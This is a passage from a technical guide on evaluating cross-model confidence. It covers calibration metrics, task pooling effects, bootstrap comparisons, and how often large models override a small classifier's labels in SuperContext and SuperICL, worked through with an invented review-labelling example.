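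Dividing by overall accuracy keeps the difference visible. The steadier model's overall accuracy is 93%, so its curve runs only from 0.98 to 1.01. A value of 1.02 means the large model is slightly more accurate in that bin than it is overall. But this scale doesn't show overall accuracy, so a model that is right 40% of the time can have the same curve as one that is right 80% of the time.

Chance correction uses the formula (a − b) ÷ (1 − b), where *a* is the model's accuracy and *b* is the accuracy of guessing. Guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. An accuracy of 60% becomes 0.20 with two equally common labels, where *b* is 0.5, and 0.58 with twenty equally common topics, where *b* is 0.05. The steadier model's curve runs from 0.82 to 0.88, so it correctly appears high and nearly flat.

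The right value of *b* is not always obvious. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses the accuracy of random guessing, while *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses the accuracy of the best constant answer. If 80% of the firm's reviews are positive, a model that labels everything "positive" is 80% accurate. The first method would give it a score of 0.60, and the second would give it 0. The second method is usually fairer, but if the mix of labels differs between bins, the firm should calculate *b* separately for each bin.

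*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024) divides accuracy by chance accuracy, which favours tasks with many options. A perfect score would be 2 on a task with two equally common labels and 20 on a task with twenty.

Min-max scaling and chance correction both use the formula (raw − low) ÷ (high − low), as given in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). The problem with the min-max curve comes from taking "low" and "high" from the curve itself, which fixed reference scores avoid. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rescales results between two reference scores, keeps values that fall outside them, and warns that aggregate scores are directly comparable only when the references are the same. Setting the references to chance and 100% gives chance correction.

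For a single task, the firm does not need to normalise. Raw accuracy with intervals is easier to read. Anyone who publishes a normalised curve should print the raw accuracies and the formula beside it.

### How pooling tasks can create a slope

Combining several tasks into one curve after normalisation can create a slope that none of the individual tasks has. In the following invented example, a large model does two tasks, and its accuracy on each is unrelated to the small model's confidence.

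| Task | Right at low confidence | Right at high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 19 of 20 (95%) | 171 of 180 (95%) |
| Grammar | 117 of 180 (65%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Both together | 136 of 200 (68%) | 184 of 200 (92%) |

Pooled accuracy rises by 24 points because most low-confidence items are grammar items and most high-confidence items are sentiment items. Within each task, the small model's confidence does not help find the large model's errors.

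Pooling items from different tasks can also reverse a slope. Suppose the large model's accuracy rises from 50% on low-confidence items to 60% on high-confidence items in a hard task, and from 90% to 100% in an easier one. Suppose also that the small model is overconfident on the hard task, with high confidence on 180 of its 200 items, compared with 20 of 200 on the easier task. The pooled accuracy then falls from 86% on low-confidence items to 64% on high-confidence items. This is an example of Simpson's paradox.

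AUROC has the same weakness. In the sentiment and grammar example it is exactly 0.5 within each task but 0.69 for the pooled items. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives a formula for this effect, which applies to tasks as follows:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within tasks + (1 − λ) × AUROC between tasks

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both items come from the same task, which is 0.43 in the example. The other pairs compare a sentiment item with a grammar item, and the confidence ranks those well (0.83) only because it tends to be higher on the easier task.

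The effect also appears in real evaluations. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) tested confidence scores on four sets of questions involving sound and images, on which accuracy ranged from about 40% to over 80%. One score, which came from asking a model how likely its answer was to be right, had an AUROC of 0.698 on the pooled questions but 0.656 when averaged over the four sets. This drop moved it from ahead of the paper's own combined score to just behind it.

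An average over tasks can also hide large differences. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), which covers 33 large models, reports an overall AUROC of 0.712 for one model's confidence. That confidence separated right from wrong answers very well on applied subjects (0.889) but no better than chance on natural science (0.485). *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) found that models could be underconfident on one task and overconfident on another. A curve that pools two such tasks could lie close to the diagonal even if neither task's own curve did.

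A pooled slope can be informative even when it comes from differences in difficulty between tasks. In the example, the large model is more reliable on the high-confidence items. But the firm already knows which task each item belongs to, so the small model's confidence is useful only if it adds information beyond that. If the firm ignored the confidence and scored every item by the large model's average accuracy on its task, the AUROC would be 0.73, compared with 0.69 using the small model's confidence.

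The same issue arises within a single task, since its items differ in difficulty. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) compared several answers to each question. One certainty score had an AUROC of 0.799 when answers to all the questions were pooled, but only 0.583 when right answers were compared with wrong answers to the same question. About 99% of the pooled pairs of right and wrong answers came from different questions, so the pooled figure mostly measured how well the score picked out easy questions. That ability is useful to a firm deciding which reviews to check, since each review needs only one label, but it would be little help in choosing the best of five answers to one question.

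The simplest protection is to draw one curve per task and to split a single task by any feature known to affect difficulty, such as language or length. If the firm needs a summary, it can compute each task's accuracy in each bin and average the tasks with fixed weights. In the sentiment and grammar example, this gives a flat line, with 80% in both bins. The averaging only works if every task has enough items in every bin.

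### The SuperContext curve

Yang and colleagues published an early curve of this kind. Their method, SuperContext, puts a classifier's label and confidence into a large model's prompt. The classifier was ELECTRA-large, which has about 334 million parameters, and the large models included ChatGPT and Llama2-7B-chat. The classification tests came from *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of eight tasks in which models are trained on one source of text and tested on others. The sentiment tests, for example, include Amazon product reviews and Yelp restaurant reviews. The benchmark is well suited to studying confidence because ELECTRA-large's average score fell from 89.2 on familiar sources to 74.6 on new ones. ChatGPT did better on these tests with the classifier's output in its prompt than with 16 worked examples.

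The plot in the SuperContext paper groups test items by the confidence of the small model, ELECTRA-large, from 0.4 to 1.0. Bars show the number of items in each bin, and a line shows the large model's "normalized performance". The plot covers 43,728 items for ChatGPT and 37,438 for Llama2-7B-chat, and for both models most items are in the top bin, from 0.9 to 1.0. Both lines rise with confidence. Yang and colleagues call this pattern a calibration law.

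The size of the rise is unknown because neither the main text nor the appendices give the normalisation formula. In slides from February 2024, Yang and colleagues describe the vertical axis only as "quantity / performance". If they used min-max normalisation, the line would run from 0 to 1 whether accuracy had risen by 3 points or 34. An appendix has a similar plot for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, but without "normalized" in the axis label. The appendix notes that this curve fluctuates at low confidence, as one would expect where bins hold few items.

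Pooling the tasks is a more serious problem. In GLUE-X, ELECTRA-large scored 94.7 on sentiment but only 37.9 on judging whether sentences are grammatical. The scales differ, because the benchmark measures sentiment by accuracy and the grammar task by Matthews correlation, on which guessing scores 0. People also did much worse on the grammar task (59.0 against 92.4), so it is likely to be hard for ChatGPT too. If ELECTRA-large was also less confident on it, combining the tasks would produce a rising line even if its confidence didn't help predict ChatGPT's performance within any single task.

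The mix of tasks changes along the confidence axis. Most GLUE-X tasks have two labels, so their confidence can't fall below 0.5, and only two tasks can supply items to the leftmost bin, which covers 0.4 to 0.5. One has three labels and asks whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other rates how similar two sentences are on a five-point scale. The first step of the curve therefore compares items from at most two tasks with items from up to eight.

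A real link within tasks is still plausible. In the running example the slope comes from a single task, and ELECTRA-large's confidence probably carries some information about which items were hard for ChatGPT. But the published curve can't separate that information from differences between tasks, or from the effect of showing the large models ELECTRA-large's answer before they gave their own.

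## Summarising the relationship in numbers

A plot shows where the classifier's confidence is informative, but summary numbers make it easier to compare several confidence signals or several large models. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), existing calibration measures need only a confidence score for each item and a judgement of whether the answer was correct. These can come from different models, so the firm can compute the cross-model form of any measure below by using the classifier's confidence and the large model's correctness on each item.

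The calculations use the 1,000 invented reviews from the running example, with each review assigned the mean confidence of its bin. With real data, the firm should use each review's own unrounded confidence for any measure that doesn't need bins.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the items:

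ECE = sum over bins of (n ÷ N) × |a − c|

Here *n* is the number of items in the bin, *N* the total number of items, *a* the accuracy in the bin and *c* its mean confidence. For the classifier's own answers, the gaps in the five bins are 5, 9, 9, 7 and 4 points:

0.10 × 5 + 0.10 × 9 + 0.15 × 9 + 0.20 × 7 + 0.45 × 4 = 5.95 points

Measured against the large model's accuracy, the gaps are 5, 3, 1, 0 and 2 points:

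0.10 × 5 + 0.10 × 3 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.85 points

The classifier is overconfident about its own answers in every bin, but its confidence nearly matches the large model's accuracy because the large model is, by coincidence, more accurate than the classifier by about as much as the classifier is overconfident. For the steadier large model, which got 91% to 94% right in the five bins, the classifier's confidence has an ECE of 11.35 points, mainly because it is far too low on the difficult reviews.

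*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that calibration depends on both the score and the data it is tested on. The paper defines that data as prompt-answer pairs, so replacing the model that writes the answers can change calibration as much as changing the prompts can.

ECE also doesn't show the direction of the error. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits ECE into overconfidence and underconfidence, which add up to the total. In the running example, the classifier's 5.95 points are all overconfidence. The large model's 1.85 points consist of 0.95 points of underconfidence, all at confidence below 0.8, and 0.90 points of overconfidence in the top bin. The overconfidence matters more to a firm that plans to leave the top bin unchecked.

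### Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, and it doesn't need bins:

Brier score = average of (c − y)²

Here *c* is the confidence for one item, and *y* is 1 if the large model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A review with a confidence of 0.96 adds 0.0016 to the total if the large model is right and 0.9216 if it is wrong. The average over all 1,000 reviews is 0.125, where lower is better.

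*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports the Brier score alongside ECE because the Brier score penalises poor discrimination as well as miscalibration. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) describe it as the sum of the squared calibration error and a sharpness term, which depends on how well the confidence score separates items. In the example, the squared calibration error is 0.0005 and the sharpness term is 0.1240, so even perfect calibration would hardly improve the Brier score.

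The Brier score also depends on how accurate the large model is, so it needs a baseline. If the firm used the large model's overall accuracy, 0.835, as the confidence for every review, the score would be 0.138. The classifier's confidence lowers this by about 10%, to 0.125. For the steadier large model, the classifier's confidence has a lower score, 0.091, but is worse than the baseline, since using 0.93 for every review would score 0.065.

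### AUROC and correlation

AUROC measures discrimination by comparing every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher + half the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of right answers above a threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, for every threshold.

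The large model got 835 reviews right and 165 wrong, which makes 137,775 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer is in a higher bin than the wrong one in 63.6% of the pairs, in the same bin in 18.3% and in a lower bin in 18.1%. The AUROC is therefore 0.636 + 0.183 ÷ 2 = 0.728. The ties come only from using bins as scores. Unrounded confidences would break almost all of them and could put the AUROC anywhere from 0.636 to 0.819, depending on how well they rank reviews within each bin.

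A simpler measure is the correlation between confidence and correctness, with right answers counted as 1 and wrong answers as 0:

correlation = covariance of c and y ÷ (standard deviation of c × standard deviation of y)

The correlation for the large model is 0.32. Correlation is quick to compute but hard to interpret. Squaring every confidence would change it, although the order of the reviews would stay the same. A score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would still have a correlation below 1, unless all the right answers shared one score and all the wrong answers another. AUROC has neither problem, so it is the better single measure of discrimination.

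### Accuracy at different levels of coverage

Suppose the firm withholds the large model's labels on the reviews where the classifier is least confident. If it releases only the top bin, coverage is 45% and the released labels are 94% accurate. Accuracy falls to 91.2% at 65% coverage, 88.4% at 80%, 86.1% at 90% and 83.5% when the firm releases everything. The area under this curve is the average accuracy over all levels of coverage:

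area = average of A(k) for k from 0 to 1

Here A(k) is the accuracy on the share *k* of items with the highest confidence. In the example, the area is 0.914. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) calls this measure AUC, which many other papers use to mean AUROC. Other researchers plot the error rate instead of the accuracy and call the area AURC, for area under the risk–coverage curve. For the same data, the AURC is 1 − 0.914 = 0.086.

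*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the area under the error curve as the expected error rate when coverage is chosen at random. A firm that already knows it will release 80% of the labels can ignore the area and should report the accuracy at that coverage, which is 88.4%.

The area rises with the large model's accuracy even when the score carries no information. The released reviews are then effectively a random sample at every level of coverage, so their expected accuracy, and therefore the expected area, equals the overall accuracy. A large model that is right 95% of the time would get an area of about 0.95 with random confidences, well above the 0.914 in the example. The steadier large model gets 0.937, although withholding adds only 0.7 points to its average accuracy, compared with 7.9 points for the first large model.

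The same thing happens with real data. Shrivastava and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its confidence on twelve sets of questions. The area was 0.960 on OpenbookQA, a science test, and 0.683 on college chemistry. But GPT-4 answered 94% of the OpenbookQA questions correctly and 52% of the chemistry questions, and its confidence was less informative on OpenbookQA by AUROC (0.656 against 0.721).

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, show why this happens mathematically. The area under the error curve equals an error rate in which each item has the weight

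weight = −ln(1 − G)

where *G* is the share of items with the same or lower confidence. The weights average 1. If errors are unrelated to confidence, the weights make no difference on average, and the result is the ordinary error rate.

The formula also gives confident mistakes much more weight. An error at the 99th percentile of confidence has a weight of 4.6, compared with 0.7 at the median and 0.1 at the 10th percentile. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this penalty is excessive. In one of their tests on photographs, one method scored better on the area than another that was more accurate and ranked its answers better. A few confident errors caused this, many of them on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabelled. A firm whose staff sometimes mislabel reviews could have the same problem.

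Traub and colleagues propose counting released errors as a share of all items, including the withheld ones. For right and wrong answers, the resulting area is

(1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

where *a* is the overall accuracy. In the example it is 0.051, so averaged over all levels of coverage, 5.1% of all reviews would get a wrong label that the firm releases. A score with no information would give 8.3%. The choice of measure can affect which method looks best: with this one, the top three of 13 confidence scores changed on five of six data sets. It still depends on accuracy by design, so a fair report gives overall accuracy and AUROC as well. Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, similarly report AUROC next to an area based on accuracy and rejection.

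Tied scores also need a rule. Suppose the firm wants to release half the labels but has only the five bins as scores. The top bin gives 45% coverage, and if the firm must treat tied reviews alike, the next possible level is 65%. Using the accuracy at 65% for every level in between lowers the area from 0.914 to 0.908. The firm could instead break ties at random, as Shrivastava and colleagues do by adding a little noise to each score. GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 for half of its answers, and random tie-breaking raised its average area from 78.8% to 80.5%. Leaving tied items in the order of the data file is risky, because the file may list easy items first.

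### Which measure answers which question

The table gives each measure for the classifier's own answers and for the two large models. The confidence scores are the same in all three columns.

| Measure | Classifier | Large model | Steadier large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 77.5% | 83.5% | 93.0% |
| Expected calibration error | 5.95 points | 1.85 points | 11.35 points |
| Brier score | 0.155 | 0.125 | 0.091 |
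| AUROC | 0.739 | 0.728 | 0.543 |
| Correlation | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Accuracy–coverage area | 0.882 | 0.914 | 0.937 |

The firm needs a good ranking to decide which answers to withhold. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) notes that researchers typically judge scores for this purpose by AUROC or similar measures rather than by calibration error. The firm can use labelled reviews to find the threshold that gives the coverage or accuracy it wants, so it doesn't matter whether that threshold is 0.8 or 0.97.

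Calibration matters when the firm reads the confidence as a probability or fixes a threshold in advance. Suppose the firm treats the classifier's confidence as the chance that a label is right, and releases only labels with a confidence of at least 90%. This works well with the first large model, because the released labels are 94% accurate and no lower confidence bin reaches 90% accuracy. With the steadier model, the firm would withhold 550 labels even though 92% of them were right.

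Overconfidence can cause much larger losses at a fixed threshold. Subramani and colleagues tested their 0.9 threshold for agents that lose nine times as much from a mistake as they gain from a right action. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using its unadjusted confidence, lost an average of 1.53 times that gain per request, so it would have done better to never act.

One confidence signal can rank answers better than another and still be worse calibrated. In Shrivastava and colleagues' tests, Llama 2's confidence ranked GPT-4's answers slightly better than GPT-4's own stated confidence did (0.657 against 0.650), but had a higher expected calibration error (0.242 against 0.164).

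None of these measures shows the gain from deferral, because each uses only one model's right and wrong answers. In the running example, deferring to the first large model gains 10, 12, 10, 7 and 2 points in the five bins, ordered from lowest confidence to highest. Deferring to the steadier model gains 41, 36, 26, 15 and 2 points. The steadier model is therefore like the imaginary one that was strong throughout, because its AUROC is only 0.543 but the gain is largest where the classifier is least confident.

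### How bins and sample size bias calibration error

Even a perfectly calibrated score will show some calibration error in a finite sample. Chance moves the accuracy in each bin a little above or below the confidence, and ECE counts both as positive gaps, so they can't cancel between bins. The average gap due to chance in one bin is roughly

0.8 × √(c(1 − c) ÷ n)

For the lowest bin in the example, this is 0.8 × √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 100), or about 4 points. Over all five bins, the weighted average is about 1.9 points. The large model's ECE of 1.85 points is therefore no evidence of miscalibration. The classifier's ECE of 5.95 points is far above the chance level, so its overconfidence is real.

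The chance level rises with fewer items or more bins. It would be about 4.3 points with 200 reviews, and about 3.4 with 1,000 reviews if each bin were split into three. Roelofs and colleagues simulated this problem and found that the bias is worst for well-calibrated models. In their simulation, detecting a miscalibration of 2% took more than 10,000 samples, and with fewer than 500, only a miscalibration above 10% was reliably detectable.

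Binning can also make the calibration error look too small, because overconfidence on some items in a bin cancels out underconfidence on others. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured error. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, one model's measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that its actual error was at least twice that.

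More bins therefore reduce one bias and increase the other. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) finds that the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the sample size, so it only doubles when there are eight times as many reviews. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) uses 10 bins, while *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* uses 20 for a version of calibration error based on squared gaps. Two calibration errors are comparable only if the formula, the bins and the sample size are similar.

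### Debiased and binless estimators

A debiased estimator subtracts the part of the error that chance would be expected to produce. Kumar and colleagues analyse one that comes from weather forecasting and works with squared gaps:

squared error = sum over bins of (n ÷ N) × [(a − c)² − a(1 − a) ÷ (n − 1)]

For the classifier's own answers, the correction lowers the squared error from 0.0040 to 0.0030, and the typical gap, which is its square root, from 6.3 to 5.5 points. For the large model, the correction is larger than the uncorrected error, so the result is slightly negative. Calibration error can't be negative, so the firm should report it as zero. Kumar and colleagues also show that the correction reduces the number of samples needed for a given relative precision, which then grows with the square root of the number of bins instead of the number of bins.

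Roelofs and colleagues propose a different remedy, which increases the number of equal-count bins until accuracy drops from one bin to the next. It was more accurate than the debiased estimator for realistic, miscalibrated models, but less accurate for perfectly calibrated ones. But like isotonic regression, it assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises, so it is a poor choice for cross-model calibration.

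Binless estimators use a smooth curve instead of bins to measure the gap between confidence and accuracy. Smooth ECE, which Subramani and colleagues use, sets the amount of smoothing from the data.

Berta and colleagues' V-ECE, the most thorough recent attempt, finds the error on one set of items and measures it on another. It fits a curve of accuracy against confidence on four-fifths of the data, then uses the curve to predict whether each remaining item's confidence is too high or too low. If the prediction is "too high", the item contributes its confidence minus its correctness. If it is "too low", the item contributes its correctness minus its confidence. The method repeats this for each fifth and averages the results. When the confidences are well calibrated, the predictions are no better than guesses, so the contributions tend to cancel. On average, the estimate is never above the true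 error.

Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators on 176 two-class classifiers, using simulated labels so that they knew the true calibration error. Most estimators that fitted and measured the error on the same data overestimated it in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of V-ECE. Yet ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins was about as accurate as the standard V-ECE, and older estimators were better at ranking models by their calibration error. These results may not carry over to a small set of reviews, because the classifiers worked on tabular data rather than text, many were already well calibrated, and each had at least 915 test items.

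Equal-count bins remain a reasonable choice for the firm, as long as it reports the chance level next to the result. If the chance level is close to the measured error, a debiased estimate is worth adding.

### Comparing two signals

AUROC has no comparable upward bias, but it is still uncertain. In the example, the 95% interval around 0.728 extends about 0.04 either way. Most of this uncertainty comes from the 165 wrong answers, since there are far fewer of them than right ones. The steadier large model made only 70 mistakes, so its interval is wider, at about 0.07 either way. Its AUROC of 0.543 could easily be due to chance.

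Suppose a second confidence signal has an AUROC of 0.708 for the first large model on the same 1,000 reviews. The intervals for the two AUROCs overlap almost completely, but this doesn't show whether the first signal is better. Both AUROCs are calculated from the same reviews, so a sample that happens to be hard will tend to lower both.

A paired bootstrap takes this into account. The firm draws 1,000 reviews at random from its 1,000, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. It computes both AUROCs on this new sample and records the difference. It repeats this at least 1,000 times and finds the range containing the middle 95% of the differences. If that range excludes zero, the firm has evidence that one signal is better. If the two AUROCs had a correlation of 0.9 across the samples, the range would extend only about 0.018 either side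 of the observed difference of 0.020, so it would just exclude zero, in favour of the first signal.

The method works for any of the measures above, but if many reviews concern the same hotel, the firm should draw whole hotels instead of single reviews. For calibration error, the debiased estimator is safer, because the repeated reviews add more chance variation to each bin and push ECE up further. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an interval for the squared error from an estimator of this kind.

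A firm that compares many signals will find some differences by luck. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores in pairs on 500 shared bootstrap samples and applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. But their significance test treats the 500 samples as separate observations, so with enough resampling even a trivial difference can look significant. The range of the differences avoids this problem, because more resampling makes its ends more precise without making it narrower.

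### Reporting each task separately

The firm should report all of these numbers separately for each task, as with the curves. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that large models are most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones, and these errors can cancel when the tasks are pooled.

ECE can vary greatly between tasks. In Shrivastava and colleagues' tests, the ECE of GPT-4's stated confidence averaged 0.164 but ranged from 0.038 on OpenbookQA to 0.420 on abstract algebra. Single tasks also have fewer questions, which raises the ECE expected by chance. Shrivastava and colleagues used at most 250 questions per task, in ten bins of roughly equal size. With 25 questions in a bin and an accuracy of 94%, even a perfectly calibrated score would have an ECE of about 0.038, so the OpenbookQA result is not evidence of miscalibration. The abstract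 algebra result is much too large to explain this way.

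## Checking whether the large model is copying, and when it should override

In the shown condition, the large model's accuracy can rise with the classifier's confidence only because the large model copies the classifier's label from its prompt. If it copies every label, its accuracy curve is the same as the classifier's reliability diagram, and AUROC, calibration error and the other measures are the same for both models.

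Partial copying has a similar effect. Suppose the firm reruns the 1,000 invented reviews with the classifier's label and confidence added to the prompt, and gets these results.

| Confidence bin | Reviews | Small-model accuracy | Overrides | Overrides that were right | Large-model accuracy, shown condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 50% | 12 | 8 | 54% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 56% | 8 | 5 | 58% |
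| 0.7–0.8 | 150 | 66% | 5 | 3 | 66.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 78% | 3 | 1 | 77.5% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 450 | 92% | 2 | 1 | 92% |
| All | 1,000 | 77.5% | 30 | 18 | 78.1% |

The large model's accuracy rises by 38 points, more than the 34 points in the alone condition. But 970 of the 1,000 answers are the classifier's own labels, so this rise is weak evidence that the classifier's confidence predicts the large model's judgement. The firm also lowered the large model's accuracy from 83.5% to 78.1% by putting the labels in the prompt.

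### How the override rate limits the difference

Wherever the large model keeps the classifier's label, both models are right or both are wrong. Any difference in accuracy must therefore come from overrides. In a bin with *n* items,

large-model accuracy − small-model accuracy = (corrections − new mistakes) ÷ n

A correction is an override that replaces a wrong answer with a right one, and a new mistake is the reverse. Neither number can be larger than the number of overrides, so

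|large-model accuracy − small-model accuracy| ≤ r

where *r* is the override rate in that bin. In the lowest bin, the large model overrode 12% of the labels, so its accuracy had to be within 12 points of the classifier's. The actual difference was 4 points.

With two labels, every override is either a correction or a new mistake, and the difference is exactly

r × (2q − 1)

where *q* is the share of overrides that are right. For the lowest bin, this is 0.12 × (2 × 8/12 − 1) = 0.04.

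A low overall override rate doesn't guarantee a low rate in every bin. The large model overrode 3% of all labels but 12% of those in the lowest bin. A bin with a tenth of the items could have a 30% override rate even if the overall rate were 3%. Low-confidence bins are often sparse, so the firm should calculate the bound separately for each one. The bound also applies only to accuracy, since scores such as Matthews correlation can change by more than the override rate.

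### Overrides in SuperContext

Yang and colleagues report override rates for SuperContext, though not for each confidence bin. ChatGPT overrode 3.02% of ELECTRA-large's answers, and 57.88% of these overrides were corrections. Llama 2 overrode 0.50%, and 52.13% of these were corrections. Because overrides were so rare, ChatGPT's overall accuracy was within about 3 points of ELECTRA-large's, and Llama 2's was within half a point.

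The published curves must therefore mostly reproduce ELECTRA-large's calibration. An appendix plots ELECTRA-large's performance against its own confidence, and performance rises with confidence there too. ChatGPT's curve could still differ from ELECTRA-large's at low confidence. If ELECTRA-large's confidence was below 0.9 on a tenth of the items, and all of ChatGPT's overrides were among those items, ChatGPT would have overridden 30% of them. Under the same assumptions, Llama 2 would have overridden only 5%.

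ChatGPT's overrides were also concentrated in two tasks. QNLI, which asks whether a passage answers a question, and the sentence-similarity task together had 13% of the items but about half of the overrides. On the other six tasks, ChatGPT overrode about 1.7% of the answers. Llama 2 never overrode ELECTRA-large on two tasks, which had 8,326 items in total.

Yang and colleagues also gave ChatGPT ELECTRA-large's answers without the confidence. On seven of the eight tasks, ChatGPT's score then matched ELECTRA-large's to two decimal places. Corrections and new mistakes are very unlikely to cancel out exactly on seven tasks, so ChatGPT almost certainly copied every answer on them. The exception was MNLI, the inference task with three labels, where ELECTRA-large scored 87.30 and ChatGPT scored 77.21. That gap means ChatGPT overrode at least 10% of the MNLI answers, usually for the worse. When the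 prompt also included the confidence, ChatGPT overrode only 1.1% of them and scored 87.24.

Adding the small model's confidence changed ChatGPT's behaviour differently on different tasks. ChatGPT made a few overrides where it had made none before, and it made far fewer bad ones on MNLI. The addition raised the average score from 78.43 to 80.05, mostly because of MNLI.

Copying was sensible here because ChatGPT averaged only 66.67 without ELECTRA-large's output, while ELECTRA-large averaged 79.86. The prompt also encouraged copying by telling ChatGPT to use the small model's prediction "as a reference to aid your judgment".

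One result doesn't fit the bound. Llama 2's average score was 2.24 points higher than ELECTRA-large's, although it overrode only 0.50% of the answers. Nearly all of this gain came from MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. The score there rose by 17 points with an override rate of 2.05%, which is impossible if the score is accuracy and both figures describe the same answers. ChatGPT's MRPC figures are also inconsistent, since its overrides imply a gain of 0.9 points but the reported gain is 0.3. The MRPC comparison with ELECTRA-large is best left out of any argument about whether the two models complement each other.

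### Overrides in SuperICL

Xu and colleagues had published a similar method, SuperICL, earlier in 2023. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on each task and put its label and confidence into GPT-3.5's prompt. The prompt also contained 32 examples from the training data, each with RoBERTa's label, its confidence and the correct label, to show GPT-3.5 when RoBERTa tended to be wrong. The table gives the results for the three tasks with override figures. SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews, labelled by sentiment.

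| Task | GPT-3.5 alone | RoBERTa-large | GPT-3.5, shown condition | Override rate | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 80.80 | 88.68 | 89.31 | 0.22% | 81.81% |
| SST-2 | 91.39 | 96.44 | 96.79 | 0.23% | 100% |
| MRPC | 60.05 | 83.09 | 86.03 | 12.50% | 64.71% |

On MNLI and SST-2, GPT-3.5 copied almost all of RoBERTa's answers. On MRPC, it overrode one answer in eight, and nearly two-thirds of those overrides were right. The MRPC result is better evidence than anything in SuperContext that a large model can give a useful second opinion, particularly because GPT-3.5 alone was much worse than RoBERTa.

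But the override figures don't fully match the scores. For MRPC they imply a gain of 0.125 × (2 × 0.6471 − 1), or 3.7 points, but the reported gain is 2.9. The test set has only 408 sentence pairs, so the discrepancy is three pairs. The other two gains are larger than the override rate, which is the upper bound on the gain: 0.63 points on MNLI with an override rate of 0.22%, and 0.35 points on SST-2 with 0.23%. The MNLI override figures fit a second MNLI test set, where the gain was 0.14 points. Some of the scores and override rates probably come from different runs. A firm can avoid this problem by calculating both from the same rows of data.

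The size of the MRPC gain also depends on which examples are in the prompt. Across five random selections, GPT-3.5 scored between 84.31 and 87.99, which is 1.2 to 4.9 points above RoBERTa.

When Xu and colleagues removed RoBERTa's confidence from the prompt, the MRPC score fell from 86.03 to 83.09, the same as RoBERTa's own score. They conclude that GPT-3.5 needs RoBERTa's confidence to determine when to override it. But GPT-3.5 scored only 83.59 when they kept the confidence and removed the 32 examples, so the confidence helped little without examples of how it related to mistakes. This evidence is weak because the comparisons seem to rest on one selection of examples, and a different selection could change the score by more than removing the confidence did.

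Another flaw in SuperICL is that its examples come from RoBERTa's own training data, which may have made RoBERTa look more reliable than it was and encouraged the large model to copy it. A firm using this method should take its examples from reviews the classifier has not seen, which would be easy to do.

### Controls that separate copying from shared difficulty

On MRPC, GPT-3.5 mostly overrode RoBERTa when RoBERTa's confidence was low. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-3.5 used the confidence. But low-confidence pairs also tend to be harder or more ambiguous, so GPT-3.5 might have disagreed with RoBERTa on the same pairs without seeing its confidence. The firm can tell these explanations apart by running the large model on the same reviews under different conditions.

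The alone condition is the most important because any link it shows between the classifier's confidence and the large model's accuracy can't come from copying. The firm can also compare the large model's answers in this condition with its answers after seeing the classifier's label, and count how often it switches to that label. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses the same comparison, sampling a model with and without a hint to establish when the hint has changed its answer.

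Some answers will change only because of random sampling. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B the same questions about city latitudes twice. Their averages imply that about 12% of its answers changed when it received no advice and couldn't see its first answer. The firm should therefore run the alone condition twice and subtract the rate at which answers change between the two runs.

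A second control gives the large model the small model's label without its confidence score. Comparing the results with those from the full prompt measures what the score adds, as in the SuperContext and SuperICL tests. This comparison doesn't show whether the size of the score matters, because any number might make the prompt look more authoritative or more doubtful.

Shuffling the confidences does test this. The firm keeps each review's predicted label but swaps confidences between reviews with the same label, so that the displayed number gives no hint about the label. The mixed hotel review might now come with "positive, 0.97", and a plainly enthusiastic one with "positive, 0.55". If the large model is using the number, its overrides will move to the reviews with low displayed confidence. If it is reacting to the difficulty of the text, they will stay on the reviews where the classifier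 was originally unsure.

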